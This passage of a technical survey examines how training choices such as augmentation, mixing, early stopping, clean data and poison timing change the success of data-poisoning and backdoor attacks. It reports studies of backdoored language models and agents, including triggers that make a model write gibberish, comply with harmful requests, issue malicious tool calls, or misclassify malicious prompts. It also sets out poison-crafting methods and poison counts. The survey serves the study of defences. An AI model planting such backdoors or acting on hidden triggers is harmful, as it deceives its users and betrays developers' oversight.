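Here $\mathcal{B}_T$ is the alignment loss from the first section, computed on transformed poisons. Nobody can evaluate the average exactly, so the attacker samples it:

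1. Draw a random shift and crop, and possibly a flip, for each poison.
2. Apply them, using interpolation to return each image to its original size.
3. Compute the alignment loss on the transformed images.
4. Differentiate the loss back through the transformation to the original pixels.
5. Update the perturbations, trim them to the allowed size and draw new transformations.

Step 4 is possible because shifts, crops and flips are linear. If a matrix $T_i$ represents the transformation of poison $i$, and $u_i=T_i(x_i+\Delta_i)$ is the transformed image, then the chain rule gives

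$$\nabla_{\Delta_i}\mathcal{B}_T=T_i^{\top}\,\nabla_{u_i}\mathcal{B}_T$$

The transposed matrix maps the gradient at each pixel back to the pixel's original position. A change that helps under one randomly drawn transformation may hurt under another, so over many steps the perturbation keeps the changes that help under most transformations. This is stochastic gradient descent on the attacker's objective averaged over transformations, much like the victim's own training.

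Geiping and colleagues ran 250 crafting steps from each of eight random starting perturbations and kept the set with the lowest alignment loss. Cutting the steps to 50 reduced the success rate from 91.25% to 40%. Fifty draws may be too few to average over the transformations, but the shorter optimization might also have weakened the poisons without any augmentation. Each draw needs no additional network, so the method takes far less computation than crafting on eight surrogates.

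The attacker prepares poisons only for the transformations they sample. Poisons that survive shifts and flips may fail if the victim blends images, changes their colours or compresses them. How much augmentation weakens the poisoning also depends on the attack. In the 2021 reruns, augmentation alone removed most of the hidden-trigger backdoor's success but reduced MetaPoison's only modestly.

### Mixing images and their labels

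Mixup replaces a training example with a weighted average of two:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad\tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

If the random weight $\lambda$ is uniform between 0 and 1, a poison mixed with a clean image keeps half of its perturbation on average. Training on the mixed label also pushes the network to change its predictions gradually between the two images. This should make it harder for poisons to create a small, isolated region around the target where the network predicts the attacker's label.

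CutMix pastes a random rectangle from image $j$ onto image $i$ and mixes their labels in proportion to area. Any perturbation on image $i$ is lost inside the rectangle and keeps its full strength outside it. Cutout also removes a rectangle, but fills it with black and leaves the label unchanged.

In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested these methods on an 18-layer network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. For the backdoor, they put a four-by-four-pixel patch on training images of one class and measured how often the network labeled patched images of another class as the first class.

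| Training | Success, whole class patched | Clean accuracy | Success, 10% of class patched | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 100% | 85% | 57% | 94% |
| Mixup | 100% | 85% | 42% | 95% |
| CutMix | 36% | 94% | 23% | 95% |

Mixup fades the patch but leaves it whole, and the patch still appears with its class's label. CutMix often covers the patch while part of that label remains, so the network has to learn other features of the class. This probably also explains CutMix's nine-point gain in accuracy. When every image in a class carries the patch, a network can recognize the patch and ignore the objects, which makes it fail on clean images of that class. Failing on one class out of ten would lower accuracy by about ten points. When only 10% of the class was patched, CutMix improved accuracy by one point. Each result is an average of four runs, which is too few to establish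 the smaller differences.

Borgnia and colleagues also tested gradient alignment with the same poison budget and perturbation limit as in the ablation. The basic attacker did not know about the stronger augmentation, while the informed attacker crafted poisons on a surrogate trained with the victim's augmentation. All victims trained without mixing still used crops and flips. Four-way mixup blends four images. MaxUp with cutout makes four cutout versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

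| Victim's training | Basic attacker | Informed attacker | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

The title's claim of no loss in accuracy holds for ordinary mixup, CutMix and cutout, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The two most effective defences against the basic attacker lowered it by five and six points. Their tradeoff is still better than that of the stronger of two settings for differentially private SGD, which reduced the informed attacker's success to 40% and accuracy to 82%.

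Borgnia and colleagues describe 20 runs per setting, each with a random target and label. Some of the averages, such as 72% and 81.25%, are impossible with 20 single outcomes, so the number of victims must have varied. If 20 is about right, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 points. Chance could then explain ordinary mixup's 18-point protection against the informed attacker, though not MaxUp's 70-point reduction. It could also explain the odd finding that an informed attacker did worse than a basic one against CutMix.

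The informed attack changed the surrogate's training, whereas Geiping and colleagues' ablation changed the transformations used for crafting. Against four-way mixup, changing the surrogate's training alone raised success from 5% to 55%, so much of the defence's effect on the basic attacker came from the victim learning differently from the attacker's surrogate. The remaining gap between 55% and 90% could come from weaker perturbations or smoother boundaries between classes.

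An attacker could also craft the poison through the mixing. Mixup is linear for a given partner image and weight, so the attacker can sample both and differentiate through the result. Crafting through many random shifts restored most of gradient alignment's success, even though an attacker can't predict which shift the victim will apply. This weakens Borgnia and colleagues' argument that CutMix resists an informed attacker because nobody can predict where the rectangle will fall. CutMix may be harder to handle because it deletes parts of the perturbation, but the experiments with the informed attack did not test this.

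*Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peery, 2023) tested mixing during the fine-tuning of a small vision transformer, with an attacker who used the same augmentation. The attacker altered 50 CIFAR-10 images by up to 32 per pixel to make the victim classify one dog as a frog. When the attacker chose the images whose gradients already aligned best with the attack, the attack succeeded in all three runs without mixing. It failed in both runs that combined mixup, CutMix and label smoothing, which spreads a little of each training label over all the classes.

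With randomly chosen images, the attack failed with or without mixing, but the average loss for the attacker's label was lower with mixing (4.4) than without (8.7). This doesn't mean that mixing helped the attacker, because a loss of 4.4 corresponds to a probability of about 1%, roughly what the usual amount of label smoothing gives each wrong class in a ten-class task. The experiment covers a single target and can't separate the effect of mixing from that of label smoothing.

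### Availability poisons and worst-case augmentation

Much of the research on availability poisoning treats it as a way to protect people's data. People alter their photographs before publishing them so that a company that trains on them without permission gets a bad model. These papers call the altered images unlearnable examples. Here the victim is the company, which tries to recover the accuracy it would have had with clean data.

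As a network learns the easy pattern in these poisons as a shortcut, its training loss falls close to zero. A transformation that raises the loss again has probably disrupted the pattern, so the victim can search for one:

$$\tilde{x}_i=T_{k^*}(x_i+\Delta_i),\qquad k^*=\arg\max_{k\in\{1,\dots,K\}}\mathcal{L}\big(F(T_k(x_i+\Delta_i),\theta),y_i\big)$$

MaxUp uses the same rule. UEraser, a defence against unlearnable examples, applies it with stronger distortions, such as shuffled colour channels. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) reports the accuracy of CIFAR-10 models trained with UEraser on eight kinds of poison. Accuracy was 87% for autoregressive perturbations, 86% for error-minimizing noise and 83% for the 16-patch pattern, but only 47% for error-maximizing noise.

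The autoregressive result is striking because the attack's success had hardly varied across the nine combinations of optimizer and schedule in the previous section, where it held accuracy to about 12%. A poison can withstand many optimizer settings and still fail against one kind of augmentation. Any other differences between the two experiments are unlikely to account for a 75-point gap.

Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, tried to learn the best transformations instead of sampling them at random. They first trained a surrogate on the poisoned data until it relied on the shortcut. They then froze the surrogate and adjusted a policy over as many as 18 operations, including shearing, colour changes and blurring, to raise the surrogate's loss. Penalties on changes in pixels and image features kept the policy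 from raising the loss by destroying the picture.

With error-minimizing noise, an 18-layer victim reached 80.0% accuracy under the learned policy and 77.3% when the same pipeline sampled operations at random. The gap was larger for another poison, NTGA (85.9% against 80.3%), and on a MobileNetV2 network (83.3% against 66.5%). Dang and colleagues conclude that the gradient-based search, not the larger set of operations, accounts for the recovered accuracy. However, for error-minimizing noise on the 18-layer network, the search added 2.7 percentage points over random sampling.

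Selecting the highest-loss version of each image mattered much more. When victims trained with the learned policy but without this selection, they fitted the poisoned training data well and stayed near 25% accuracy on clean images. Some of the sampled transformations left the shortcut intact, and the network kept using it. Dang and colleagues therefore used UEraser's schedule, which makes this selection for an initial period of training. However, UEraser increases training on CIFAR-10 from 30 to 200 epochs.

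The learned policy also specialized, and random sampling gave better accuracy on autoregressive poisons and another kind not used in the search. Augmentation optimized against one poison may therefore work less well against others, which is the same difficulty an attacker has when optimizing poisons against one augmentation.

### Simple image compression

A victim can also compress every image once before training. This nearly isolates the effect of distortion, because the network receives the same compressed poison each time. JPEG compression represents blocks of an image as sums of waves and rounds away much of the fine detail, where many crafted perturbations lie.

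*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) measures how JPEG compression changes the perturbations in 50 poisoned images. These poisons interfere with teaching an image generator a new object or person from a few pictures. Before compression, the perturbation values clustered around two peaks. After strong compression, they formed a single bell-shaped distribution, as if random errors had replaced the designed pattern. The same loss of structure could weaken poisons against classifiers, although it might not affect a classifier that learns a coarse colour pattern.

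ISS, a defence against unlearnable examples, compresses images with JPEG, converts them to grey and reduces the number of colour levels. Dang and colleagues point out that poisoners can easily prepare for so few transformations. The rounding in JPEG has no useful gradient, but an attacker can replace it with an approximation when crafting the poison. Dang and colleagues already do something similar for the operations in their policy that can't be differentiated directly.

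### Poisons built for augmentation the attacker does not know

Poisoners have adopted random transformations too. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) presents a method that samples augmentations when it trains the surrogate and again when it updates the poisons. Each update has the form

$$\Delta_i\leftarrow\operatorname{Clip}_\varepsilon\Big(\Delta_i-\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{\Delta_i}\mathcal{L}\big(F(T(x_i+\Delta_i),\theta),y_i\big)\Big),\qquad T\sim\mu_s$$

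The distribution $\mu_s$ contains the augmentations the poisoner expects, and $s$ sets their strength. The method thus combines the two preparations that Geiping and colleagues and Borgnia and colleagues tested separately. It is also meant for contrastive learning, in which a network learns, without labels, that augmented versions of the same image belong together.

The poisoner still has to choose $\mu_s$. For a poisoner with no access to the victim's training, *ARMOR* (2025) selects a surrogate augmentation strategy by comparing distributions of images. It reports better protection than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a smaller version of ImageNet and a face dataset. The choice is still a guess, and if the victim uses an augmentation that was not among the poisoner's candidates, it could affect the poison in ways the poisoner did not plan for.

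A poisoner can also use a simpler pattern, which has less fine detail for augmentation to destroy. One method changes a single pixel in each image, and *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) says it resists strong augmentation better. Shifting or flipping an image moves the pixel, but there is no larger pattern to break up. Cutout could remove the pixel entirely, so the method's resistance should depend on which augmentation the victim uses.

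Poison designed to withstand a different defence may also hold up better against augmentation. Robust error-minimizing noise is designed to survive adversarial training, in which the victim trains on small worst-case changes to the pixels. In the UEraser comparison, victims who trained on data with this noise recovered 78% accuracy, compared with 86% for ordinary error-minimizing noise. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) considers both adversarial training and the mixing methods as defences against its own poison, and reports that the poison performs strongly under adversarial training with several limits on the pixel changes.

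## Training length and later clean training

Augmentation changes each copy of a poison that the victim trains on. Training length changes how many copies it trains on, and how much clean data comes between and after them. "Training longer" can mean four different changes:

| Change | Uses of each poison | Clean data |
|---|---|---|
| More epochs on the same dataset | More | Same examples, repeated more often |
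| More clean data in a single pass | Same | More, mixed in with the poisons |
| Poisons arrive earlier or later | Same | Same amount, in a different order |
| Clean training after the poisons | Same | More, all of it after the last poison |

Extra epochs give the poisons more chances to affect the model, whereas clean training after the last poison can only make the model forget them. Results on one kind of longer training may therefore be of little use in predicting the effect of the other.

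### Repeated passes over the same poisons

Huang and colleagues followed victims through 200 epochs of training on the same data. The victims were 20-layer networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The poisons were perturbed dog images meant to make the victims classify one bird image as a dog. They trained 72 victims with different seeds at each of three poison budgets: 0%, 0.5% and 5% of the training set.

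The bird's adversarial margin started out about the same for every victim, then split into three bands. Without poisons, the margins rose to around 12 and levelled off, so the attack failed in every run. With 5% poisons, they fell to around −6, and the attack succeeded almost every time. With 0.5% poisons, they drifted down slightly and then stayed near zero for the rest of training, with some above zero and some below.

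The victim would not have noticed any of this. The networks fitted the training set perfectly after about 50 epochs, and validation accuracy levelled off near 80% at the same point, with no visible difference between budgets.

The margins also fluctuated a lot, both between training steps and between models. When they lie near zero, these fluctuations can let the stopping epoch decide the outcome. Write the margin at epoch $k$ of a run as

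$$m_k=\mu+u+v_k$$

where $\mu$ is the average over runs, $u$ is the lasting difference between this run and the average, and $v_k$ is the fluctuation at that epoch. Suppose that $u$ and $v_k$ are normally distributed and that the fluctuations at two distant epochs are independent. If $\mu=0$, the probability that the same run succeeds at one of these epochs and fails at the other is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\rho,\qquad\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{\operatorname{Var}(u)+\operatorname{Var}(v_k)}$$

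If half of the variance is lasting ($\rho=0.5$), the attack's outcome differs between the two epochs in a third of runs, and if 90% is lasting, it differs in 14%. For a strong attack, with a mean margin two standard deviations below zero, the outcome differs in fewer than 5% of runs whatever the value of $\rho$. Huang and colleagues do not separate the two kinds of variation, so $\rho$ is unknown for their victims.

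The learning rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150 probably help to stabilize the outcome, because smaller steps should change the margin less. A victim that stops training at epoch 60 stops before the first cut, while the steps are still large.

Stopping training too early can also weaken the attack, because these poisons act gradually. In another test, with perturbed frogs and a target airplane, crafting lowered the surrogates' average margin two training steps ahead from about 9 to about 4. The margin never fell below zero, yet victims that completed their training on the poisons misclassified the airplane. In one successful attack with 50 poisons, the target's features moved steadily towards the poison class until the last epoch. But more epochs do not always help the attacker. In Wang and colleagues' code models, one trigger worked far better after four epochs than after ten.

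### Early stopping and how fast networks learn poisons

Many victims stop training when accuracy on held-out data no longer improves, or keep the weights from the best epoch, rather than fixing the number of epochs in advance. In their backdoor experiments, Truong and colleagues stopped training after five epochs without improvement. Training lasted 14.6 epochs on average for a 50-layer residual network and 26.5 for NasNet-Mobile, a small network.

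Truong and colleagues varied the opacity of triggers that cover the whole image. A fully opaque trigger makes all triggered images identical, so the success rate can only be 0% or 100%. In one CIFAR-10 setting it was 0%, although fainter versions of the trigger had worked. They attribute this partly to noise in training at the epoch where it happened to stop.

Availability poisoning lowers the model's ordinary accuracy, so the victim can use that accuracy to choose when to stop training. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, measured how much of the damage early stopping avoids. They trained 18-layer networks for 100 epochs on 25 kinds of poisoned CIFAR-10, and compared the final test accuracy with the highest test accuracy at any epoch.

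| Poison | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Error-maximizing, 250 crafting steps | 57.30% | 8.15% |
| Error-maximizing, 100 crafting steps | 45.02% | 11.59% |
| Pixel noise, same for each class | 66.58% | 11.64% |
| 4 patches, same for each class | 24.51% | 11.45% |
| 16 patches, same for each class | 24.54% | 20.32% |
| Error-minimizing, different for each image | 33.77% | 32.83% |

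The 250-step poison is the strongest in the table by final accuracy, and error-minimizing noise is the weakest. If the victim can stop training at the best epoch, the patches are the strongest, and error-minimizing noise leaves accuracy more than 20 points lower than the 250-step poison does.

The researchers attribute the difference to how quickly networks learn each poison. Peak accuracy tended to be lower when the training loss first fell below 0.5 at an earlier epoch. A network that needs several epochs to find the shortcut probably learns some real features of the images first, and stopping training before it finds the shortcut preserves them.

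Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call the 250-step poison seven times less effective when training stops at epoch 8, based on the ratio of the accuracy at that epoch to the accuracy at the end of training. The change is smaller when measured by lost accuracy. A similar network reaches about 94% on clean CIFAR-10, so the poison lowers the victim's accuracy by about 85 points at the end of training and 36 points at the best epoch, or about two fifths as much.

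The researchers describe early stopping as a passive defence that works even if the victim does not suspect poisoning. Like tuning regularization, however, it requires clean validation data, so the highest accuracy on the test set is the best a victim with such data could achieve.

A targeted attack leaves validation accuracy unchanged, so a victim who selects the epoch by that accuracy picks almost at random among margins that fluctuate from epoch to epoch.

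### More clean data in a single pass

Developers of large language models usually train on most of their pretraining text only once, so a longer run uses more text. If an attacker controls a fixed number of poisoned documents, they make up a smaller share of the text in a longer run. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tests whether this dilution protects the victim.

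The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. This gave 24 combinations of model size, training length and number of poisoned documents, and they trained each with three seeds, for 72 models in all.

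The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of the text each model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisons, but the attack failed with 100.

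For the 600-million-parameter model, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens, and for the 13-billion-parameter model they made up 0.00016%. The larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text but was just as easy to poison. However, model size and data grew together, and larger models may learn more from each example, which could cancel the effect of dilution. The runs with half and double the data help separate these effects because they vary the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size. The poisons worked about equally well in those runs.

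"Near-constant" is still a rough description, because the researchers tried only three budgets. The number required could lie anywhere between 100 and 250, so it could differ between models by more than a factor of two without showing up in the results.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, using 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For $\beta$ poisons in a dataset of size $n$, the success rate roughly followed

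$$\text{success}(\beta,n)=0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

According to this curve, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit as well, so the curve summarizes their experiments rather than establishing a general law.

The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. When GPT-3.5-turbo was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples to answer in German after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell by a factor of 16. The required number hardly depends on dataset size, but an attacker still has to guess the victim's learning rate.

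### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can even make an attack work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the original model, Qwen3-8B, on these lists for ten epochs, and the copies never answered in German. But when the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean lists that the original model had written for other users, the copies answered in German to 72% of prompts mentioning Michael and to none mentioning other names.

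Longer training does not explain why mixing in clean data raised the success rate. Copies of the model trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as the largest mixture, still never answered in German. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean data gave a success rate of at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, success was highest (59%) when 30% were poisoned, and zero when all of them were.

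Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, and a version with two features is enough to see how it works. Let $a$ be the strength of the features that mark the task (continuing a list of numbers), and $b$ the strength of the trigger. The model predicts the trait with $aw_1+bw_2$, where 1 means that the trait is present, and pays a penalty $\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ for large weights. After training on $n$ poisons alone, its prediction for a prompt with the trigger but a different task is

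$$bw_2=\frac{n\,b^2}{\lambda+n(a^2+b^2)}$$

If $a=3$, $b=1$ and the penalty is small, this is about 0.1. The task and the trigger always appear together, so the model gives most of the credit to the task, which has the stronger features. Clean examples show the task without the trait and push $w_1$ towards zero. With enough of them, the prediction becomes

$$bw_2=\frac{n\,b^2}{\lambda+n\,b^2}$$

which is close to 1. Clean data of the same kind therefore teaches the model that the trigger is what matters.

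The effect also appeared in a small network that classified handwritten digits. It was trained on 500 images with a white patch and the wrong label "7", along with clean images of other digits. The network misread 9.8% of patched images of those other digits as 7s. This rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled images of the same kinds of digit as the poisoned ones.

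This is consistent with the pretraining result. A pretraining corpus already contains so much ordinary text without the trigger that adding more may provide little new contrast. Clarke and colleagues started from datasets with no such text, and unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect by itself. They ran most settings only three times, which is enough to establish a rise from 0% to 72% but not the exact shape of the curve.

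*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect of clean data in 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B. The backdoor made the model add a malicious tool call once the system date reached a chosen year. When the poisons did not outnumber the clean examples, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor made the malicious call on at most 2% of ordinary prompts. When the poisons outnumbered the clean examples, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. Most of these models learned to make the call but, without enough clean examples for contrast, did not learn to restrict it to the trigger dates.

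### When the poisons arrive

An attacker who posts documents on the web doesn't control when during training the victim will use them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* examines timing by resuming Pythia's pretraining from saved checkpoints. The backdoor in these experiments was meant to make the model switch from English to German.

Starting from the halfway point, the researchers varied how many batches contained poisons and how much of each such batch was poisoned. Success depended mainly on the total number of poisons seen so far, but the model needed more in total when each poisoned batch contained more of them. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and packing the poisons into fewer batches reduces the number of those updates. Each batch contained 1,024 sequences, so a few hundred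 poisons scattered through a whole pretraining run would rarely land in the same batch.

The section on published attacks compared checkpoints taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 batches. At the same low learning rate, four fully poisoned batches, or about 4,100 sequences, were enough for the attack to succeed from each checkpoint. About the same number was enough at the original learning rates, across three seeds. Progress was noisier at the earliest checkpoint, which fits the step-size condition, since larger steps can overshoot.

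In fine-tuning, the timing of the poisons made a clearer difference, and spreading them evenly through the data worked best. When they all came at the beginning, the clean examples that followed removed most of their effect. Placing 100 or more poisons at the end worked well with a constant learning rate but failed when the rate declined steadily to zero.

Suppose 100 poisons and 100 related clean examples make up the last 2% of 10,000 training examples. If the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero, it averages 1% of its starting value there, compared with 50% over the whole run. Each late poison therefore moves the weights about a fiftieth as far as it would if the poisons were spread evenly through training. The learning rate schedule, which the attacker doesn't know, thus matters as much as the position of the poisons.

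The learning rate doesn't fully explain why the timing of the poisoned examples matters. With a constant learning rate, 20 poisoned examples left a backdoor when they came first in training but not when they came last. Clean training seems to have made the model harder to poison afterwards without fully erasing a backdoor it had already learned. The researchers have no good explanation for this.

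### What repeated small runs say about one large run

A developer trains a frontier model once, because each run is so expensive. Experiments with several seeds estimate the probability that an attack on such a run would succeed, but usually from very few repeats. If all $n$ of $n$ independent runs succeed, the success probability $p$ could still plausibly be as low as the value that solves

$$p^n=0.05$$

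For three runs, the bound is 37%. All 24 models trained with 250 poisons in the gibberish experiment learned the backdoor, which raises the bound to 88% if models of different sizes have the same probability of success. The similar results across sizes support this assumption within the tested range. Applying it to a model many times larger, with a different data mixture and further training stages, is an extrapolation.

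Small experiments are least useful for predicting the result of a single run when the number of poisons is close to the minimum needed. In Pallakonda and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, no model learned the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisons, even when poisons made up almost half of the data, and most models learned it with about 1,000 or more. Between those counts, they trained four models per combination of settings, each with a different seed. In one combination, the four models' final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The average success rate would describe none of these models well, and a victim could not tell from the loss how often the attack would succeed on its own model.

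*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows how using a single seed can hide this zone. The victim was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned to detect malicious prompts, and the backdoor made it classify them as harmless. With one seed per setting, success was 1.7% with 10 poisons and 100% with 25, which looks like a sharp threshold. Lelle then trained with three seeds at each poison count from 15 to 24. Average success rose gradually from 31% to 94%, with a dip from 79% at 21 poisons to 69% at 22. The standard deviation between seeds reached 22 percentage points at 22 poisons but was 2 points at 23.

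Each of these success rates is measured on 60 test prompts. If outcomes on different prompts were independent, the standard deviation at a 69% success rate would be about 6 points. The observed spread is larger, which suggests that some runs learned the trigger better than others, as in the WaNet experiment in the section on random seeds. Lelle's seed also determines which examples are poisoned, so only part of the spread comes from randomness in the victim's training.

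The same problem affects pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned to plant a backdoor triggered by a rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agents ran the attacker's command on 10.5% of prompts, averaged over three seeds. When the researchers placed the same string on its own in the prompt, the average was 12.5%, but the three seeds ranged from 1.9% to 22.4%.

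Hu and colleagues had the resources for only one seed at lower poison rates. Their comparison run, with 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, had a success rate of 20.0%, so the other two seeds at that rate must have averaged under 6%. Success fell to 0.8% with 0.01% of the corpus poisoned and was 1.4% with 0.0005%. They attribute the slight rise to chance. The size of the initial drop is just as uncertain, because it depends on which of the three seeds is the starting point.

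### Clean training after the poisons

Victims often continue training on data they trust more than the original dataset. Truong and colleagues tested this by retraining backdoored image classifiers on a clean set a quarter as large as the poisoned one. The table shows the attack success rate before and after retraining for two triggers, a black square and a faint wave pattern across the image.

| Network and dataset | Square, before | Square, after | Wave, before | Wave, after |
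|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, flowers | 75% | 8% | 24% | 6% |
| NasNet, flowers | 65% | 18% | 18% | 6% |
| NasNet-Mobile, flowers | 33% | 5% | 14% | 6% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 74% | 4% | 90% | 6% |
| NasNet, CIFAR-10 | 74% | 9% | 63% | 8% |
| NasNet-Mobile, CIFAR-10 | 67% | 5% | 79% | 8% |

A few epochs of retraining were enough, and accuracy hardly changed. Some of the remaining attack successes are probably ordinary mistakes. A flower classifier with 88% accuracy and errors spread evenly over the four wrong classes would give each wrong label to about 3% of images. The 18% for NasNet is well above that, so part of the backdoor survived. Retraining also failed against some full-image triggers that were opaque enough.

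Results for language models have been more varied. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* inserted a backdoor that made Pythia switch to German, then continued pretraining the model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how it had been inserted, even though every version started near 100% success. One version weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Success right after poisoning is therefore a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last.

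Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero. This test favours the defender, because choosing these examples requires knowing roughly what the backdoor does.

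Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor persisted much more strongly in their agents. After pretraining, they put the models through clean supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. For the 4-billion-parameter agents with an ordinary-looking trigger, success was low before these stages because the models had not yet learned the chat format in which the agents operate. It was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three stages. Clean training made the backdoor usable, so testing only after pretraining would have underestimated it.

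Their numbers are hard to compare with those for images. Hu and colleagues gave an agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if the attack worked in at least one. If an attempt succeeds with probability $q$ on every prompt, the reported rate is

$$1-(1-q)^{32}$$

and 92.7% requires a $q$ of only about 8%. If $q$ varies between prompts, the average must be higher than this, but the reported rate alone does not show by how much. The 32 attempts use the same trained model, so they reflect randomness in generating text and not in training.

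Hu and colleagues also used a much larger dose, 0.1% of the corpus or about 500,000 documents, compared with the 250 that were enough for gibberish. Their clean data taught the agents to use the command line and would not be expected to contradict the backdoor, whereas Truong and colleagues retrained on the task they had poisoned. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) uses a design that can help separate these explanations. Its experiments plant a backdoor through a dataset for classifying sentence sentiment, then fine-tune the model on a clean version of that dataset, and then on programming and mathematics.

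## How an attacker can hedge against unknown settings

The attacker has to finish the poisons before the victim picks a training recipe, so one way to hedge is to craft poisons that work against many possible victims. The attacker could aim for a high average success rate across those victims, or a good success rate against the most resistant one.

### Average and worst-case goals

Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of recipes the victim might plausibly use, and let $p_r(\Delta,t)$ be the success probability over random seeds, as before. If the attacker believes that recipe $r$ has probability $w_r$, the average goal is

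$$\max_{\Delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ \sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}}w_r\,p_r(\Delta,t)$$

The worst-case goal needs no probabilities:

$$\max_{\Delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ p_r(\Delta,t)$$

An invented example with two recipes shows how the goals can conflict.

| | Success under recipe 1 | Success under recipe 2 | Average, equal weights | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons A | 95% | 35% | 65% | 35% |
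| Poisons B | 60% | 55% | 57.5% | 55% |

Poisons A are better on average, but only if the attacker believes recipe 1 has a probability above 36%. Poisons B are better in the worst case.

If an attacker has one victim and good information about its likely recipe, the weighted average is the attack's probability of success. The worst-case goal makes more sense if the attacker has no basis for choosing the weights, or if the victim might choose its recipe to resist poisoning. Both goals average over seeds. Taking the worst case over seeds would be useless, because even an attack that succeeds in 99% of runs would score zero.

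A single run's success is either 0 or 1, which gives the attacker no gradient to follow, so attackers minimize a loss instead. The poisons with the lowest loss may not be the ones that succeed most often, because the loss has no upper limit and one victim on which the attack fails badly can outweigh several on which it succeeds. The type of loss may matter too. When Geiping and colleagues replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with one based on the margin, gradient alignment's success fell from 91% to 78%, but the test covered ten poisoning cases, so the gap could be chance.

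### Averaging over surrogates

An attacker can't average over every possible victim but can train a sample of $K$ surrogates and minimize their mean loss:

$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(\tilde\theta_k(\Delta)\big)$$

Here $\tilde\theta_k(\Delta)$ stands for the weights of surrogate $k$ after a few simulated training steps on the poisoned data. In MetaPoison, Huang and colleagues use 24 surrogates, the first trained for one epoch, the next for two, and so on. At each crafting step, they simulate two training steps from every surrogate and change the poisons to lower the average loss. They then train each surrogate for one more epoch on clean data. A surrogate that reaches the end of the cycle gets new random weights and starts again.

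Staggering exposes the poisons to every stage of the cycle, while reinitialization adds more sets of initial weights. If the cycle lasts 24 epochs, about one surrogate restarts at each step, so 60 crafting steps use roughly 84 sets instead of 24. This may explain why reinitialization raised success from 51% to 60%, although part of that gain may be chance.

The number of surrogates had a clearer effect. Poisons crafted on a single surrogate were ineffective, and success rose with the size of the ensemble until it levelled off near 24. Diminishing returns are expected from sampling, because the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Going from one surrogate to 24 cuts that error by about 80%, while going from 24 to 48 removes only 29% of what remains.

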